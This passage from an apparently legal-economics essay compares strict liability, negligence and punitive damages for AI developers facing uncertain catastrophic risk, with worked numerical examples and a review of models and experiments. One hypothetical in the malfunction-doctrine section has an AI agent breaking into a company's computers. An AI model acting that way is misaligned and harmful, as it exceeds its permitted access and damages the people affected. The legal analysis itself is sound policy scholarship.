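and chooses the level of care x that minimises

a(x) + w × D(x),

where a(x) is the cost of care and D(x) is the damage an accident would do. It adds care until the next dollar would reduce w × D(x) by less than a dollar. An injurer is pessimistic if α is above π, which makes w higher than the estimate, and optimistic if α is below π.

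Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of damage, and a developer's best estimate of its probability is 10%. The developer can prevent a share s of the damage by spending $100 million × s², so each further reduction costs more than the last. The sum of this spending and the remaining damage, weighted by w, is lowest when s = w/2. In the table, the optimist and the pessimist both have a δ of 0.2.

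| Developer | Weight on an accident | Damage prevented under strict liability | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt about the 10% | 10% | 5% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Optimist, α = 0 | 8% | 4% | $160,000 | $250,000 |
| Pessimist, α = 0.6 | 20% | 10% | $1 million | $250,000 |

If 10% is the right estimate, the efficient amount to spend on care is $250,000. Under strict liability, the optimist spends too little and the pessimist spends four times the efficient amount. Under negligence, if the court requires $250,000 of care, both spend that amount. The pessimist avoids liability by meeting the standard, so it has no reason to spend more. The optimist could save $90,000 by spending less, but it would then be liable for any accident, which it estimates would cost $7.68 million.

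An extreme optimist would ignore the standard. Chakravarty and Kelsey calculate that this would require a δ above about 97.5% in this example, which means almost no confidence in the estimate. Teitelbaum therefore concludes that neither regime is efficient in general, but that negligence withstands ambiguity better. Under negligence the injurer only has to decide whether to meet the standard, while under strict liability it must work out exactly how much care to take.

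### What the models assume about courts and care

Teitelbaum's result holds only if the court does not share the injurer's doubts. Chakravarty and Kelsey suggest that a court may have data on similar accidents, but no such data exist for the first AI catastrophe. Negligence keeps the developer's mistakes from affecting the level of care, but the court's mistakes still affect it, because developers will follow the wrong standard if the court sets one. The optimist in the example would meet any standard that cost less than $7.84 million, about 31 times the efficient amount.

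The models also make a negligent injurer pay for the whole accident. In *Carroll Towing*, however, the owner of the *Anna C* bore only a share of the damage that a bargee would have prevented. Marcel Kahan showed in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989) that this limit removes the sudden jump in liability when care falls below the standard. In the example, an optimist who spends $160,000 instead of $250,000 fails to prevent another $1 million of damage. At a weight of 8%, that adds $80,000 to its expected costs, less than the $90,000 it saves. It would therefore breach the standard and take the same care as under strict liability. The pessimist would still comply, so negligence would correct only the pessimist's mistake.

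Chakravarty and Kelsey make another assumption that matters more for AI, which is that care reduces the size of the damage rather than the probability of an accident. They assume this because they doubt that someone who does not know a probability can know how care changes it. They expect most of their results to have counterparts when care reduces the probability instead, but the pessimist's extra caution seems to be an exception. If care lowers π, the δα part of the weight does not change. Suppose a precaution halves the 10% probability of the $100 million accident. A developer with no doubts values the precaution at $5 million. The optimist and the pessimist both value it at $4 million, because each gives its probability estimate only 80% of the weight.

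Under this model, ambiguity would make even a pessimistic developer spend less on a shutdown mechanism, for much the same reason that maximin never requires one. A developer that followed maxmin expected utility would spend more. Chakravarty and Kelsey also acknowledge that their finding about the robustness of negligence does not hold under the smooth ambiguity model. How strict liability affects care thus depends on which model describes the developer, and the experiments suggest that no single model fits everyone.

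### Victims' care and punitive damages

In Chakravarty and Kelsey's model, victims can take care too. For instance, a hospital that relies on an AI system could keep a manual backup. Under strict liability, victims take as little care as possible because the injurer will compensate them. Under negligence, they bear their own losses whenever the injurer meets the standard of care, so they protect themselves. This favours negligence for outages and data losses, but less so for disasters that kill people, because people have good reason to avoid death whoever pays afterwards.

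Courts cannot observe every kind of care. Chakravarty and Kelsey give the example of the quality of the cement in an oil well, and an AI developer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read alerts from a monitoring system. Chakravarty and Kelsey propose a rule that combines negligence with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. An injurer that fails to take the required care pays for the loss. An injurer that takes the required care pays nothing if the damage is below a threshold, but if the damage is above it, the injurer pays the victim for the loss plus a fine.

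Under this rule, ambiguity aversion leads the injurer to give extra weight to its worst outcome, the fine, and the victim to give extra weight to an uncompensated loss. Each then acts as though it would bear the full cost of its own carelessness. Without ambiguity, no division of the loss can achieve this, because each party bears only the share that the other does not.

The proof assumes that both parties are averse to ambiguity. Chakravarty and Kelsey regard aversion as the usual response in experiments, but they note that a minority of people seek ambiguity, most often when they face losses or very unlikely events, and many accidents involve both. The proof also assumes that the size of the damage depends only on how the parties behave, so parties who take the right care never trigger the fine. An AI accident could exceed any damage threshold through bad luck, and a careful developer would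 then pay the fine. Chakravarty and Kelsey accept that the right fine depends on how averse the injurer is, which a court may find hard to measure, and that a large fine may lead a company to give up the activity.

### Counting the victims' aversion as a cost

Teitelbaum treats the injurer's response to ambiguity as a distortion for the law to correct. Franzoni takes Ellsberg's side and regards ambiguity aversion as a reasonable response to poor evidence. On this view, living with an unknown risk is itself a harm, and the law should count it. Under negligence the court would set the standard of care x that minimises

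x + p(x)h + ½[ρp(x)(1 − p(x)) + θσ²(x)]h².

Here x is in dollars, h is the harm, and p(x) is the average estimate of its probability. ρ is the victim's aversion to risk, θ is the victim's aversion to ambiguity, and σ²(x) is the variance of the estimates, which measures how widely they spread. The first two terms come from the Hand formula, and the last is the amount a victim would pay to remove the uncertainty.

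A victim's aversion to ambiguity raises the standard of care if and only if more care brings the estimates closer together. Suppose a victim could lose $100,000, has a θ of 0.0004 and is indifferent to ordinary risk. Two precautions each lower the average probability from 2% to 1%.

| Equally credible estimates before | Estimates after | Expected harm prevented | Value with ambiguity counted |
|---|---|---|---|
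| 1% and 3% | 1% and 1% | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| 2% and 2% | 0% and 2% | $1,000 | $800 |

If each precaution cost $900, the Hand formula would require both, but Franzoni's court would require only the one in the first row. The other precaution replaces an agreed risk with a disputed one. An untested AI safeguard might do the same if some experts thought it would work perfectly and others thought it would do nothing. Alary and colleagues found a similar reversal for people protecting themselves.

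The choice of regime depends on who can better tolerate the uncertainty. If damages are fully compensatory, strict liability places all of it on the injurer, while negligence places all of it on the victims once the injurer meets the standard of care. A manufacturer with better data and access to insurance may be better able to bear it. Strict liability also lets a court divide the uncertainty between the two sides by awarding less than full damages, which gives it a slight advantage when both are equally averse to ambiguity.

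A large number of victims can reverse this. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) finds negligence preferable when there are many victims and their harms are correlated, as when a design flaw affects every car of one model. It finds strict liability preferable when one person's harm is unrelated to another's and the injurer tolerates uncertainty no worse than the victims do, as with the occasional foreign object in a bottle. The cost of uncertainty grows with the square of the loss, so it is a million times higher when one company bears a $1 billion loss than when a million equally averse people bear $1,000 each.

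Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so harms from a model used by millions of people would often be correlated. This argument therefore seems to favour negligence. But the formula is an approximation that works best for small losses, and it treats harm as a loss of money, even though a death can't be divided into small shares. A large company can also spread a loss among its shareholders, which reduces the advantage of leaving it with the victims.

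### An experiment with the two regimes

Pannequin and Ropaul, in *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, tested strict liability and negligence on 122 people near Paris in 2015. In each round a participant had 10,000 units of experimental money, worth €10, and could cause an accident that damaged the environment. Spending up to 1,000 units on care reduced the damage from 10,000 units to as little as 1,800. Participants either knew that the chance of an accident was 10% or knew only that it was 0%, 10% or 20%. Under strict liability the participant paid for all the damage, while under negligence anyone who had spent at least 400 units on care paid nothing. In some rounds participants could also buy insurance for 10% of the amount covered.

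Pannequin and Ropaul treat 400 units as the socially optimal amount. The table shows how often participants spent more.

| Conditions | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Known probability, no insurance | 51% | 4% |
| Ambiguous probability, no insurance | 69% | 4% |
| Known probability, insurance available | 28% | 2% |
| Ambiguous probability, insurance available | 29% | 4% |

Under negligence, most choices were exactly 400 units in all four conditions, while fewer than half were under strict liability. Ambiguity increased overspending by 18 percentage points without insurance, but hardly at all with it.

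Aversion to ambiguity explains little of this. Only 8% of the participants were averse to ambiguity, while 43% liked it, and those who liked it also overspent when they had no insurance, contrary to the theory. The size of the incentives may explain more. Under strict liability, spending 500 units instead of 400 raised a participant's average cost by 20 units, or two cents. Spending 300 cost nothing extra on average, because the 100 units saved exactly offset the greater expected damage. Under negligence, spending 300 instead of 400 raised the average cost by 420 units. Participants also knew that the critical value was exactly 400, so the experiment shows that people will meet a clear standard when falling short is expensive, but a developer waiting to learn which expert a jury will believe has no clear standard to meet.

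### Losses larger than the developer's assets

In Pannequin and Ropaul's study, every participant could afford to pay for the damage, and they leave insolvency for later research. In Franzoni's model the injurer cannot escape responsibility, and in Chakravarty and Kelsey's model wealth makes no difference. These conditions would not hold if a developer with $100 billion caused a $1 trillion catastrophe.

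Such a developer can lose only a tenth of what the catastrophe costs, so under strict liability the mechanism is worth only a tenth as much to it. The most it would pay falls from $337 million to about $34 million if it averages the experts' estimates, and from $1 billion to $100 million under maxmin expected utility, so it would not buy the $200 million mechanism in either case. A developer that averages the estimates would need almost $600 billion of assets to justify the purchase. Pessimism adds little incentive to buy it, because the worst outcome for the company is bankruptcy, whether the catastrophe costs $1 trillion or ends civilisation. The fine that Chakravarty and Kelsey propose for the largest losses adds no incentive once the damage alone exceeds the developer's assets.

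Negligence may work better here. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that it can lead injurers to take proper care even when they have too little money for strict liability to motivate them. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a developer that omits a required mechanism must pay for any catastrophe that follows. Its expected liability is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it buys the $200 million mechanism. But if it has to pay only for catastrophes that the mechanism would have prevented, its incentive is again no more than $100 million, even on the high expert's figures. After a catastrophe, the evidence might not show whether the mechanism would have prevented it, and a jury might then hold the developer liable for all of the harm.

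Liability insurance would add another party able to pay. But insurers also have limited assets, and they charge more when experts disagree. The developer's estimate would matter less than the insurer's, and the premium would encourage care only if the insurer could check the developer's conduct.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*), Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and addresses losses too large to compensate. A developer cannot pay for such a catastrophe, and after human extinction no court would exist to make it pay. Weil would therefore collect in advance, by adding punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of something much worse. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but he would allow them without either.

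Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe that nobody could compensate. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller accident, which happens one time in a hundred, the court must set punitive damages at

$100 million / 1% = $10 billion.

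A developer with $100 billion could pay this, and the prospect of paying it would encourage precautions against the catastrophe as well as the accident. The proposal therefore offers a way to deal with insolvency, which the models of ambiguity do not.

However, the court needs the probability of the catastrophe, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. If experts' estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages range from $1 billion to $100 billion. At the highest figure, the developer would lose everything it owns over an accident that did $100 million of damage. The court would have to average the estimates or guard against the worst, just as it would in deciding breach. It would also need the probability of the smaller accident, though it could estimate that more easily if such accidents were fairly common.

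American courts would resist awards of this size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards well above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The awards in this example are 10 to 1,000 times the compensatory damages. Chakravarty and Kelsey point out that the Court reduced the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, originally about $5 billion, to about half a billion.

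### Developing negligence instead

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the earlier paper with Van der Merwe and colleagues, gives a qualified defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is flexible enough for systems that can do almost anything, and that it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

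For example, suppose a new system would produce $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer would keep $2 billion, and would cause $3 billion in expected harm even with reasonable care. Under strict liability the developer would not release it, although releasing it would bring society a net gain of $7 billion. Under negligence the developer would release it. But negligence can also allow the release of systems that do more harm than good. If the total benefit were only $2 billion and the developer kept all of it, a careful developer would still release the system, at a net cost to society of $1 billion, unless a jury found the release itself negligent.

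Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law so that plaintiffs have less to prove. When a model behaves much as a human criminal or deliberate wrongdoer would, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. This "malfunction doctrine" has a precedent in the law on defective products. A company whose computers an AI agent had broken into would not need to identify a precaution the developer omitted or estimate what it would have achieved. The doctrine keeps part of the advantage of strict liability without making developers pay for every harm. But it leaves open what the jury should do if the developer replies with evidence that the only available precaution cost $200 million and that most experts thought it nearly useless.

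Ramakrishnan argues that no liability rule solves the problem of finding out how dangerous these systems are. Society relies heavily on developers to investigate the risks, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking for dangers and disclosing what they find. Strict liability might weaken one reason for silence, since a plaintiff would no longer need the developer's records to prove breach. But those records could still help to prove causation, or to justify punitive damages based on the danger of a larger disaster. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. A regulator deciding whether to require the $200 million mechanism would need the same three estimates as a court, but it could order more tests before a catastrophe, while a court would learn only afterwards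 that they had not been done.
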